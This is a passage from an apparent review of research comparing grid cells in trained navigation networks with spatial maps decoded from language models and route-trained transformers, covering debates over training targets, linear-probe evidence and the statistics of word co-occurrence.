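In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often a network that learns to path-integrate also learns a grid. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the target, the type of recurrent network, the activation function, the training algorithm and several other settings. A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide. It passed the grid test if at least one unit had a gridness score above 0.8. This standard was lenient, since some units met it with a three-sided pattern that never repeated.

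Most of the networks learned to navigate. Of those, fewer than 10% had even one possible grid unit, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' online summary of the paper. That percentage depends on which settings they tried, and they deliberately searched near settings that had produced grids before, so it doesn't measure how likely grids are in general. It is more useful to know which choices determined whether grids appeared.

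The training target mattered most. Networks trained to output coordinates, or distance and direction, never developed grids, and neither did networks trained on Gaussian place cells. Grids developed only when the target had a negative surround of a particular shape. The papers by Sorscher's group described the target as one Gaussian bump minus a wider bump of equal height. The group's code instead divided each bump by the total over all the place cells before subtracting, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a difference of softmaxes.

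Dividing each bump by its total changes which waves dominate. Suppose the second bump is twice as wide as the first. It covers four times the area, so the division makes it a quarter as tall, and the difference at the centre of the field is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the narrow bump has a width of 12 cm, the difference turns negative about 23 cm out and adds up to roughly zero over the whole arena. Such a field favours waves of intermediate frequency. With bumps of equal height, the difference is zero at the centre and negative everywhere else, so the lowest-frequency waves dominate and no grid forms.

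Schaeffer and colleagues also tried other ratios between the two heights, including many in the narrow range where the theory allows grids. Only one of 1,086 runs scored better than the softmax version. Its height ratio was about 3.6, close to the 4 in the example, but two runs with the same settings and different random starting points scored badly.

The width of the target fields also mattered. Grids were much rarer at 11 or 13 cm than at 12 cm. Networks that did form grids nearly always formed just one module, and its spacing grew with the target width. Because the programmer chose the width, the spacing couldn't serve as a prediction about brains. When the researchers gave the targets several fields of different sizes, as real place cells often have, the networks navigated as accurately as before but no longer formed grids.

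The results of Schaeffer and colleagues are strong evidence that path integration alone doesn't produce grids. They are weaker evidence against Cueva and Wei, because the settings they list don't include the noise, activity penalty or training algorithm of the 2018 model. If Cueva and Wei's result depends on that combination, it may still be real, but it wouldn't be generic.

### Reply and counter-reply

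Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that all this was consistent with their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". They also argued that grids still form when the target's width changes, and released code in which Gaussian targets did produce lattices.

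In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered these points with new simulations. The reply had tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm, in networks of 4,096 units instead of 1,024. When Schaeffer's group repeated their own sweep from 8 to 20 cm in the larger networks, the grids were still fragile. The new code for Gaussian targets used a different network, similar to Banino's, with 50% dropout. Its lattices were square, and with less dropout they vanished, although the network still tracked its position. In the group's earlier networks, Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm gave patterns no more regular than filtered noise.

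They also reported that, in networks trained with the recommended settings, non-negative firing raised the scores for both hexagons and squares, and the same network often contained units of each kind. The theory doesn't predict this, since under it non-negative firing should favour hexagons.

Their main complaint was that the theory is about training targets and hardly about path integration. It explains which patterns best reproduce a given set of place cells, and networks trained only to reproduce that target, with no velocity input, can also develop grids. Sorscher's group had shown this too, so the two sides disagree less on this point than the tone of the exchange suggests. If grids appear exactly when the target favours the right frequencies, then the target is responsible for the hexagonal pattern. Path integration still contributes by giving the lattices a shared orientation, as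 Dorrell and Whittington note.

To see whether real place cells resemble the training targets, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked two of the theory's assumptions against recordings in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*. One is that the similarity of place-cell activity at two locations depends only on the displacement between them. In 320 recording sessions, the similarity departed from this rule far more than it did in the artificial place cells used for training. The theory requires the rule to hold only approximately, and a statistical test can't show how large a departure it could tolerate. But the researchers also computed the leading eigenvectors of the real similarity tables. These should be waves if the theory applies, but they weren't periodic in the sessions the paper displays.

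The other assumption is the negative surround. Place cells' firing does not show one. Nor did published measurements of voltage inside the cells, which could have revealed a surround too weak to affect firing. Sorscher's group had suggested that the target might instead represent only the input that place cells receive from grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no experiment that could test this.

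Dorrell and Whittington's 2026 review partly supports both sides, and Sorscher, Khona and Schaeffer all read drafts of it. Dorrell and Whittington don't consider fine-tuning a decisive objection, because the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem, because hexagons in this framework depend on them and nobody has found evidence for the surround. They also agree that the framework doesn't explain why an animal has several modules.

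### Grids without the surround

Other networks reach hexagons with more plausible targets, but they need another constraint in its place. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, used ordinary Gaussian place cells and required that

‖v(x + Δx) − v(x)‖ = s‖Δx‖

for small steps. Here v(x) is the population's activity at position x, and s is a constant. A step of 1 cm must change the activity by the same amount wherever the animal is and whichever way it goes. With this rule, hexagons appeared in several kinds of recurrent network, and the experiments indicated that the rule was crucial. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) had already obtained hexagons from a similar condition, in a mostly linear network that could integrate accurately over long distances. Xu and colleagues built in separate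 modules from the start, each with its own value of s, so their model doesn't explain why modules exist.

The Tolman–Eichenbaum machine (Whittington and colleagues, 2020) belongs to a family of models that give each action its own matrix. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) describes it as learning maps of rooms and of other structures, such as family trees. The machine keeps its code for location separate from what it observes there. Each action, such as a step north, updates the location code through its matrix, and the machine uses the updated code to look up what it last observed at that location. Hexagonal grids appeared in the location code, but here too the designers had divided the code into modules beforehand.

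Whittington and colleagues later showed that the machine can take the form of a transformer. A transformer processes all the items in a sequence at once, so it needs position codes to mark where each item belongs. These codes track word order in most language models, but in the transformer version of the machine they are the location codes, which the action matrices update at every step. The network recalls past observations by comparing its present location with earlier ones. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) shows units resembling grid cells in a transformer with such recurrent position codes.

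The design is slow because the network has to apply the matrices one after another, and it also requires someone to specify the actions in advance. Rambaud and colleagues replaced the matrices with learned rotations, whose angles the network can add up. On the circular track with 12 positions, a step forward could turn one dial by 120° and another by 90°. The first dial would return to its start every three steps and the second every four, like the two grid modules in that example. If each item in the sequence turns the dials by a fixed amount, the result is exactly rotary position encoding, a method many language models use to keep track of word order. Such models therefore contain a repeating code at several scales, but engineers built it in, and it encodes positions in a text.

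Schaeffer's group also built a model that does produce grids. In their 2022 paper they had suggested demands that might be enough to produce them, including non-negative activity, path integration, a very large coding range and resistance to error. In 2023 they trained a recurrent network with a matrix for each movement and no place-cell target. According to Dorrell and Whittington, training rewarded the network for giving different places distinct codes and for representing equal steps by equal changes in activity, while limiting its capacity. The network developed several aligned grid modules. The reward for distinct codes was the same nonlinear objective that Dorrell and colleagues had used to obtain three modules from 64 neurons.

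| Model | What the network had to produce | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Two coordinates | Often square grids, with bands and border units |
| Banino and colleagues | Gaussian place cells, with heavy dropout | Roughly hexagonal patterns, disputed as noise |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Place cells with a negative surround | One aligned hexagonal module |
| Xu, Gao and colleagues | Gaussian place cells, with equal steps | Hexagons, in modules assumed beforehand |
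| Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) | Distinct codes for places, with equal steps | Several aligned hexagonal modules |

The last model is the best evidence that requiring efficient path integration can produce the brain's grid code. It doesn't contradict the study of 11,000 networks, because its designers required much more than an accurate estimate of position. But they knew what they were looking for when they chose those requirements. Like other models with a matrix for each movement, it also has no counterpart to the brain's cells that respond to both grid position and heading.

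### Grids that do no work

Standard recurrent networks, which receive velocity as an ordinary input, could in principle develop such cells. Dorrell and Whittington report that Schøyen and colleagues, and separately Pettersen and colleagues, instead found band-like units in them, which fire in parallel stripes across the arena. These units seem to do the path integration, and the network can still track its position without its grid cells.

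Chu and colleagues (2025) explained how this works. The network splits the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones, each handled by a ring of cells like the module on the circular track. The rings can be pictured using a floor with two sets of evenly spaced parallel lines that cross at 60°. Each time the animal crosses a line in the first set, activity moves to the next cell in a ring of three. Each cell is therefore active at every third line, so it fires in stripes. A second ring does the same for the second set. A cell that fires only when one particular cell in each ring is active will fire where their stripes cross, and these crossings form a hexagonal lattice.

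That extra cell looks like a grid cell, but it only reads the output of the two rings, so both rings keep counting if it is deleted. In the trained networks, the grid appears because the training objective rewards it, and the network forms it by combining the bands.

In the attractor model of the brain, by contrast, grid cells track position together with cells that respond to both position and heading. Evidence from spike timing and from mice with disrupted grid cells favours this account. Brains may also have band-like cells, since Cueva and Wei cite a 2012 report of such cells in rats, with less distinct bands than in their model. But trained networks and the brain apparently produce similar firing maps through different mechanisms, and Dorrell and Whittington list this discrepancy as unresolved.

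Comparisons with brain recordings can miss a difference of this kind. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) trained networks on place cells with a surround and used the networks' firing maps to predict those of cells in the mouse entorhinal cortex. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the best networks did nearly as well as recordings from other mice. They suspect that this was partly because the networks' units had many different firing maps, which gives a linear regression more to combine whether or not the network works like a brain. They trained the same five types of network and found that those with more varied maps had higher published scores, though they caution that a correlation across so few designs isn't strong evidence. Even a perfect score wouldn't show which cells do the integrating, because the regression uses only where each cell fires.

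### Sufficient settings and predicted codes

If a network learns to path-integrate and develops a grid, then its task, target, architecture and training settings are together sufficient for a grid. To predict the code from the task, we would need most networks that learn the task to develop grids, or a reason to choose the settings that produce grids that doesn't depend on already knowing about grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from these networks before their discovery. They contrast these networks with attractor models, which predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship in different environments and states, and that the population's activity would form a doughnut shape. Later recordings confirmed both predictions.

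Several objectives can also lead to the same code, so finding hexagonal patterns in a network doesn't identify the problem the brain solves. Dorrell and Whittington are more hopeful. They argue that trained networks let researchers test many hypotheses quickly, and that repeated rounds of simulation and theory have nearly settled which ingredients matter: path integration, an accurate code for position, and biological limits such as low, non-negative firing. They add that this took a decade of intense argument about a system with an unusually simple structure.

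The contravariance principle helps to explain why most of the networks didn't develop grid codes. Tracking a position in an empty box is an easy task, as the success of thousands of small networks shows, and easy tasks have many solutions. A harder task, such as covering a large territory with few cells and unreliable signals, might have fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly expect different systems to share the abstract variables that a task requires, but not the responses of single cells, unless the systems also share constraints such as energy costs and the number of neurons. A decoder could extract the animal's position from every network that passed the navigation test. The gridness score is computed for one unit at a time, so it doesn't measure whether these networks also shared a representational geometry.

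## Maps decoded from language models, and what word statistics alone produce

The navigation networks were trained to track a simulated animal's position. A language model has no position to track, yet a linear probe can recover a map of the world from its activity. Later work has shown that word statistics already contain much of this map, and has explained mathematically why. This weakens an earlier interpretation by some researchers, who took the map as a sign that language models go beyond word statistics.

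### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT. In 2023 they ran the names of 39,585 places with frequently viewed Wikipedia articles through the Llama-2 models. They recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of each name and fitted a probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude from it. On places not used to fit the probe, R² was 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter model, where 1 is perfect prediction.

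Accuracy rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones, and adding a question about the place's location to the prompt made little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world, and concluded that the evidence favoured the second.

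They also found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's and whose responses tracked location. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates, so they are better evidence than the probe alone that the model itself picks out something related to location, but they don't show what the model does with it. In *Muddles about Models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that a correlation with space or time isn't a causal model of either.

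### What held-out places test

Testing a probe on new places shows that it hasn't just memorised names. But if researchers choose the test places at random, nearly all of them will be in countries that also appear in the probe's training data, and a much cruder solution than a map will score well.

Suppose a model's activity had a separate direction for each country, active only when a place name belonged to that country. The probe could give the French direction a weight of 47, the average latitude of the French places used in the fitting, and do the same for every other country. It would predict 47° for both Lille (50.6°) and Marseille (43.3°), and it would do reasonably well on French towns that weren't used in the fitting. The model would represent only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

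Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by leaving one whole country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.07 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.16 when it didn't. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the geometry was in the model, since a model might also have directions for larger regions, which would put a left-out country near its neighbours.

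### Fifty cities in three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, had already recovered rough maps from newspaper text without a neural network. They counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph and compressed the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word. They then arranged 50 large American cities in two dimensions using only the similarities between their vectors. The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Their explanation was that "cities that are located together are debated together".

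*Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) points out that the similarities used to build these maps couldn't separate latitude from longitude or show whether north and south were swapped. A linear probe avoids this problem because researchers train it on thousands of true coordinates. Some of the improvement between 2009 and 2023 therefore comes from the decoding method, and the rest from the models and the far larger amount of text they were trained on.

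### The same probe on fixed word vectors

Gurnee and Tegmark didn't try their probe on simpler representations of text. Barenholtz (2026) did in *World Properties without World Models*, using the same places, the same split into fitting and test sets, and the same kind of probe. He replaced Llama-2's activity with static word embeddings, which are learned from which words occur near each other and give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors.

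With these averages, R² was between 0.50 and 0.59, depending on the embedding and the coordinate. So fixed word associations could account for more than half of the variation that the probe explained in Llama-2.

Two places with the same name get the same averaged vector, so Barenholtz also used entity vectors, which belong to individual Wikipedia articles. An algorithm learns each one from the words around links to its article and from the other articles linked with it. The table compares the representations on the 5,984 test places that had an entity vector. The within-country correlation measures how well the probe orders places inside their own country. To compute it, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left.

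| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz describes the entity vectors as matching Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model. They match on R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so placing a few locations on the wrong continent can cancel out many small improvements. Pythia seems to place most locations much more accurately but to make some very large errors.

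R² is also a poor test of a world map because a predictor can score highly without any information about where places lie within their countries. Barenholtz built a predictor that received each place's true country and predicted the average position of that country's places. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any model. When he replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average of its predictions for places in the same country, its R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

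Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors therefore came from putting places in the right country. This advantage came from the processing in the model's layers. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to the pieces of a name before its first layer, R² was about the same as for static embeddings.

On a slightly larger test set, Llama-2's within-country correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. These figures understate what the model's activity contains, because the probe was fitted to minimise error over the whole world, so its weights mainly separated countries. Barenholtz also removed from the activity everything a linear map could predict from a place's country, and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe's R² was close to zero, as expected, but its within-country correlations were 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2's activity therefore contains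 information about where places lie within a country, as well as which country they are in. Some of this within-country information was also in the static vectors, and removing that part lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. The rest could come from richer word associations than static vectors can hold, or from something of a different kind.

Barenholtz's hardest test left out a whole continent at a time. Every representation then did worse than guessing the missing places' average position. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude.

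The longitude error is weaker evidence against an internal map than it looks. If a model represented longitude perfectly, as a position on a circle, a probe could be trained to convert that position into degrees using places spread evenly between 20° west and 180° east. The best-fitting linear probe would put New York at about 46° east, in the Caucasus, an error of 120°. It would misplace somewhere at 100° west by 180°. Llama-2's median error was about 152° when the Americas were left out of the probe's training, so this part of the test can't show whether the model represents longitude well or not at all. Latitude doesn't wrap round, so the median latitude error of 34° when Europe was left out is harder to explain away.

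To find out what a probe on static vectors could be detecting, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were more similar to those of place names further east, west, north or south. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were more similar to the names of eastern places, the names of American universities to western ones, and "dengue" to southern ones. For some individual words, this similarity correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, though none of the words specifies a location.

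Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even of held-out items, can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. He doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world. He recommends that researchers report every decoding result next to the result for static embeddings. He points out that the entity vectors have an unfair advantage, since they come with each place already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and he leaves aside experiments that change a model's activity or study its behaviour.

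### Why word counts produce a map

In the earlier example of four towns on a ring road, a small table of co-occurrences produced a map because co-occurrence depended only on the distance between towns. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that real text has roughly this property, called translation symmetry, and work out what follows for word embeddings.

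Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j occur near each other. The assumption is that

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

for some function C. Relative to chance, two towns 100 km apart would then occur together equally often whether they were in Ohio or in Oregon.

Training a word embedding is roughly equivalent to choosing vectors with inner products that reproduce a table with the entries

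M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This is close to PMI when the association is weak. The best vectors come from the table's leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, and translation symmetry makes those eigenvectors waves. For words spaced evenly around a ring, with position x running from −1 to 1, the vector is

w(x) = (a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

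up to a constant and a rotation. The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. If it falls exponentially over a distance σ, then aₙ is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), so slow waves are stronger than fast ones. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half as strong as the first and the third about a third as strong.

The slowest pair of waves puts the words on a circle. The months of the year form a clear circle both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

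This also explains why a linear probe can read off a coordinate. The probe adds up waves to approximate a straight line, and each further wave improves the approximation. For places spread evenly around a ring, the slowest sine wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the three slowest give 0.83 and the ten slowest give 0.94. A probe could therefore predict longitude very well even if no part of the model stored longitude as such. Karkada and colleagues prove that in two dimensions, accuracy improves more slowly as the probe gets more waves. Consistent with this, Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe limited to the strongest directions of variation in Llama-2 recovered the order of places with fewer directions than it needed for their actual coordinates.

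Places on a real map aren't evenly spaced, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically from a table in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The strongest eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, for instance from one coast to the other. Word embeddings, a text encoder and Gemma 2 2B all showed similar patterns. This is weaker evidence than the months provide, because the researchers compared the patterns and chose the theory's two parameters by eye. They also had to set aside Gemma's strongest pattern because it reflected which state names the model splits into two pieces.

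The symmetry is only approximate. The two world wars make visible kinks in the embeddings of years because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. A town with a famous battle or football club should distort a map similarly.

### Removing the direct evidence

If the map depended on sentences that mention two places together, deleting those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues carried out the equivalent test on months. They took counts from English Wikipedia for a vocabulary of 25,000 words and reset every count of two months occurring together to the value expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of the analysis because it is also a verb.)

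Their explanation is that the use of many other words depends on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Time of year is a latent variable, meaning that it affects which words appear even if the text never states it. They say a similar argument applies to geography, where the place a passage is about affects which crops, rivers and surnames it mentions.

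In the spatial version, let x be the location that a passage is about, and give each word i a home location xᵢ. The word's probability in that passage is P(i)[1 + g(x − xᵢ)], where the function g is highest at zero and falls with distance. If words occur independently once the location is fixed, averaging over all locations gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(xᵢ − xⱼ)]

where K measures how much the areas around the two home locations overlap. Co-occurrence again depends only on separation, which the first argument had to assume. If N words depend on location in this way, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. Deleting the counts among a dozen place names changes a fixed number of entries, so for large N it hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

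Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't seasonal, didn't restore it.

An earlier study, *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2021), points the other way. It found that standard models of word statistics could no longer reproduce maps when word co-occurrence was experimentally controlled. The two results are compatible if a map survives only when enough other words carry the same information, as the experiment with number words suggests. But Karkada and colleagues deleted months, not cities, so how well a geographical map would survive such deletions is still unknown.

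On the latent-variable account, superficial statistics and a representation of the world are less distinct than Gurnee and Tegmark's question implies. Co-occurrence counts reflect the layout of the world because what people write depends on where things are. An embedding can place two towns close together even if no text mentions both. That makes it more than a record of which names occur together, but still less than a system that can plan a route between the towns.

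Text also improves the maps that can be decoded from models that learn from pictures. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, fitted linear probes to predict where photographs had been taken. The average R² was mostly below 0.3 for models trained only on images, but exceeded 0.4 for the larger models trained on both images and text. A model with 600 million parameters trained on images and their captions did better than an image-only model with 7 billion, although both were trained on the same dataset. Captions often name places, which a picture of a street may not identify. Training on images alone and training on images with text therefore led to noticeably different representations of the same world, at least at the sizes tested.

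### Spheres and loops

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory beyond rings and flat maps. They prove that the transformations that leave the co-occurrences unchanged determine the functions that make up the embedding. These functions are sines and cosines for shifts around a ring, and spherical harmonics, their equivalent on a sphere, for rotations of a sphere. The three harmonics that vary most slowly across the sphere are a point's x, y and z coordinates, so an embedding dominated by them is shaped like a globe.

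Their first new case is the chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up or down in pitch, or swapping major and minor chords in a particular way, leaves the pattern of co-occurrences roughly unchanged. The theory's predicted arrangement of the 24 major and minor chords matched the learned embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

The second case is the night sky, where other researchers had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues showed that the activity of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, also contains the next harmonics, as their theory predicts. The match with true positions on the sphere was 0.92, against 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. Word counts from four stargazing guides gave 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. This second result isn't fully independent, because they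 chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books whose word counts they had checked, picking those that already followed the angles between objects. They add that many families of words have no such symmetry, and that their theorems cover word embeddings, so applying them to large language models is based on observation.

The Earth is a sphere, so a good map of it shouldn't have an edge in the middle of the Pacific. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a linear probe that uses the activity of Llama-3-8B to place landmarks on a globe. The average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles. The test was a little generous because it excluded about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks, those whose country the model couldn't name correctly.

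Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the loop more directly, using commercial text encoders without fitting a probe. They chose a few places at the two ends of a range, subtracted the vectors at one end from those at the other, and ranked the other places along the resulting axis. With only two pairs of places, the positions of famous landmarks along the axis correlated with their true longitude at 0.94 and with latitude at 0.80. Four places are far too few to determine where every country lies on an axis, so the layout must come largely from the encoder. This partly answers the objection about a list of countries.

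To test whether longitude wraps round, they divided the world's large cities into three arcs: Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They scored the order of the cities in each arc with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the reverse. The scores were 0.79, 0.45 and 0.85, respectively.

The third arc is the informative one because it crosses the date line. If the encoder represented longitude as a straight line from west to east, an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would separate the two sides of the Pacific correctly but reverse the order of the cities on each side, and τ would be about zero or below. If the encoder only separated Asia and Oceania from the Americas, with no order within each, τ would be at most about 0.5. The observed τ was 0.85, which suggests that the order continues across the date line.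 But each arc had its own axis, so the three may not join into one circle, and the text included each city's country, which may explain part of the result. Feuerstein and colleagues regard the result as suggestive and are still testing a circular projection.

### Inside a city

The maps get much worse at smaller scales. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested schools, churches, bridges and other sites in New York City, and R² was only 0.22 to 0.36. When they left out a whole borough, the largest model's error was 0.43, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They had expected poor results because most of these sites are obscure. The reason is the same under the latent-variable account, because few words in general text depend on which part of a borough a passage is about.

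In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Los Angeles and London. They collected neighbourhood descriptions from Airbnb listings, then gave three language models, with 9 to 20 billion parameters, the coordinates of a listing and asked them to write a description that fitted the place. Before any further training, two models scored below a baseline that picked a description at random, and the third was about level with it in Los Angeles and slightly better in London. When the researchers clustered the models' internal activity and coloured a map by cluster, the colours were scattered almost at random.

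They then tuned the models on pairs of coordinates and descriptions, leaving out whole regions of each city. Some versions received the coordinates as text, and others as a list of 144 numbers that change smoothly with location. After tuning, a probe predicted location from the models' activity more accurately. The clusters formed connected districts when the model received the 144 numbers, and were more fragmented when it received the coordinates as text.

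The tuned models also did better than copying descriptions from the four nearest listings when describing the missing regions. In Los Angeles, one model's descriptions scored 0.533 for similarity to the real ones with coordinates as text and 0.552 with the smooth encoding, compared with 0.521 for copying. These gains are small, but they are better evidence of spatial knowledge than the clusters. The smooth encoding already gives neighbouring places similar inputs, so the connected districts may partly be a copy of the input.

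The poor results before tuning also don't show that the models had learned nothing about either city. Chu and colleagues gave them coordinates, while Gurnee and Tegmark used place names. A model might have learned a lot about Santa Monica but not which neighbourhood lies at a given latitude and longitude.

### Waves without hexagons

Karkada and colleagues point out that the firing of grid cells can also be described as a sum of a few waves. They suggest that a network trained to predict an animal's next position from its past routes would develop such waves by itself. Two of the grid-cell theories use the same mathematics: the one that finds the main components of place-cell activity and the one based on which places follow which. In all these cases the waves follow from translation symmetry, so finding them in both a brain and a language model is weak evidence that the two have solved the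 same problem.

In the grid-cell derivations, hexagons came from waves of intermediate frequency, but in word embeddings the lowest-frequency waves are the strongest. Their broad gradients are well suited to separating Europe from Asia, whereas a repeating lattice would give the same code to places thousands of kilometres apart.

Unlike firing rates, the numbers in a word vector can be negative, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged. Word statistics therefore don't determine what any single unit should do. The waves that Karkada and colleagues found are directions of variation across many units, and there is no reason to expect a single unit to have a hexagonal map.

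Pairs of sine and cosine waves would let a model update a position step by step, but predicting the next word in ordinary prose seldom requires such updates. The closest task in text is probably arithmetic on a cycle, such as working out which month comes five months after November. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use wave-like representations for such arithmetic, so a model may learn to move around a circle when that helps it predict the text.

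## Transformers trained on routes: when a map forms and is used

A language model's training text contains so many hints about geography that nobody can say exactly which ones produced the map a probe finds. A transformer trained only on routes is easier to study. Researchers choose the world, so they know its true layout, and they can change the kind of route without changing the world. They can also alter the network's activity to test whether it uses a map or merely contains one.

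### Removing, transplanting and adding activity

A transformer holds a vector for every word or symbol in its input, and each layer updates these vectors. Ablation removes part of this activity, for instance by setting it to zero. If performance falls, the network probably depended on that part. Patching copies activity from one run of the network into another. For example, a researcher can take a route that ends with a turn to the east, replace the vector for that turn with one from a route that ends with a turn to the north, and check whether the network now predicts the place to the north. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activity, such as one associated with a particular street corner, to test whether the network then behaves as if the route had reached that corner.

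Any of these changes can disrupt a network simply because such activity never occurred in training, so researchers repeat the test with a random change of the same size. Specific effects are also more convincing than general ones. Wrong directions after an edit may only show that the edit did damage, but a network that gives correct directions from the place the researcher added must be using the edited information.

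### Exploring and planning on a small grid

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on walks around a 4 × 4 grid. Each place had a random two-letter name, and each move was a compass direction. The names changed with every walk, so the network couldn't store one map in its weights and had to work out the layout again for each walk.

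The exploration model learned to predict the next move and place in random walks of 120 steps. The planning model received a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once and learned to produce a shortest path between two of them. The researchers also made a hybrid by training the planning model further on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as input.

Only the exploration model developed clear coordinates. A linear probe's R² for a place's position rose from 0.15 in layer 1 to 0.93 in layer 8 of 12. The probe's directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. In layers 11 and 12, places instead clustered by the moves available from them, which suits layers that are about to output a move. The four central places, which allow every move, formed a single cluster, while each corner had its own.

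With very little context, the exploration model seemed to rely on a simpler rule. After two or three steps its predicted moves were always legal, and it slightly favoured reversing its last step, which is always possible. Accuracy fell to 71% at about 11 steps as this bias faded, then rose above 96% after 30 steps, when the walk had revealed more of the grid. Even at its strongest, the bias made reversing only about 12% more likely than a typical legal alternative, but that is enough to decide the model's top choice if the bias is consistent.

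Ablation gives better evidence of two procedures. Baumgartner and colleagues erased the vectors for all the earlier direction words at the input to one layer at a time, then tested whether the model could complete a loop by naming the place where it began. For a step out and a step back, accuracy was already 100% when they erased the vectors at layer 2. Several attention heads in layer 1, components that move information between positions in the sequence, drew on the place before last, which is all this task requires. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they erased the vectors at early layers but 100% from layer 8 onwards. By then the model had moved the information it needed from the direction words to other vectors.

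The researchers also took layer 1's output for a direction word in one walk and patched it into a second walk. In 97.4% of trials, the model then named the place that lay in that direction from its current position in the second walk. Layer 1 therefore produces something like a general instruction, such as "go one step north". This resembles the requirement in the grid-cell derivations that a step should have the same effect wherever it starts.

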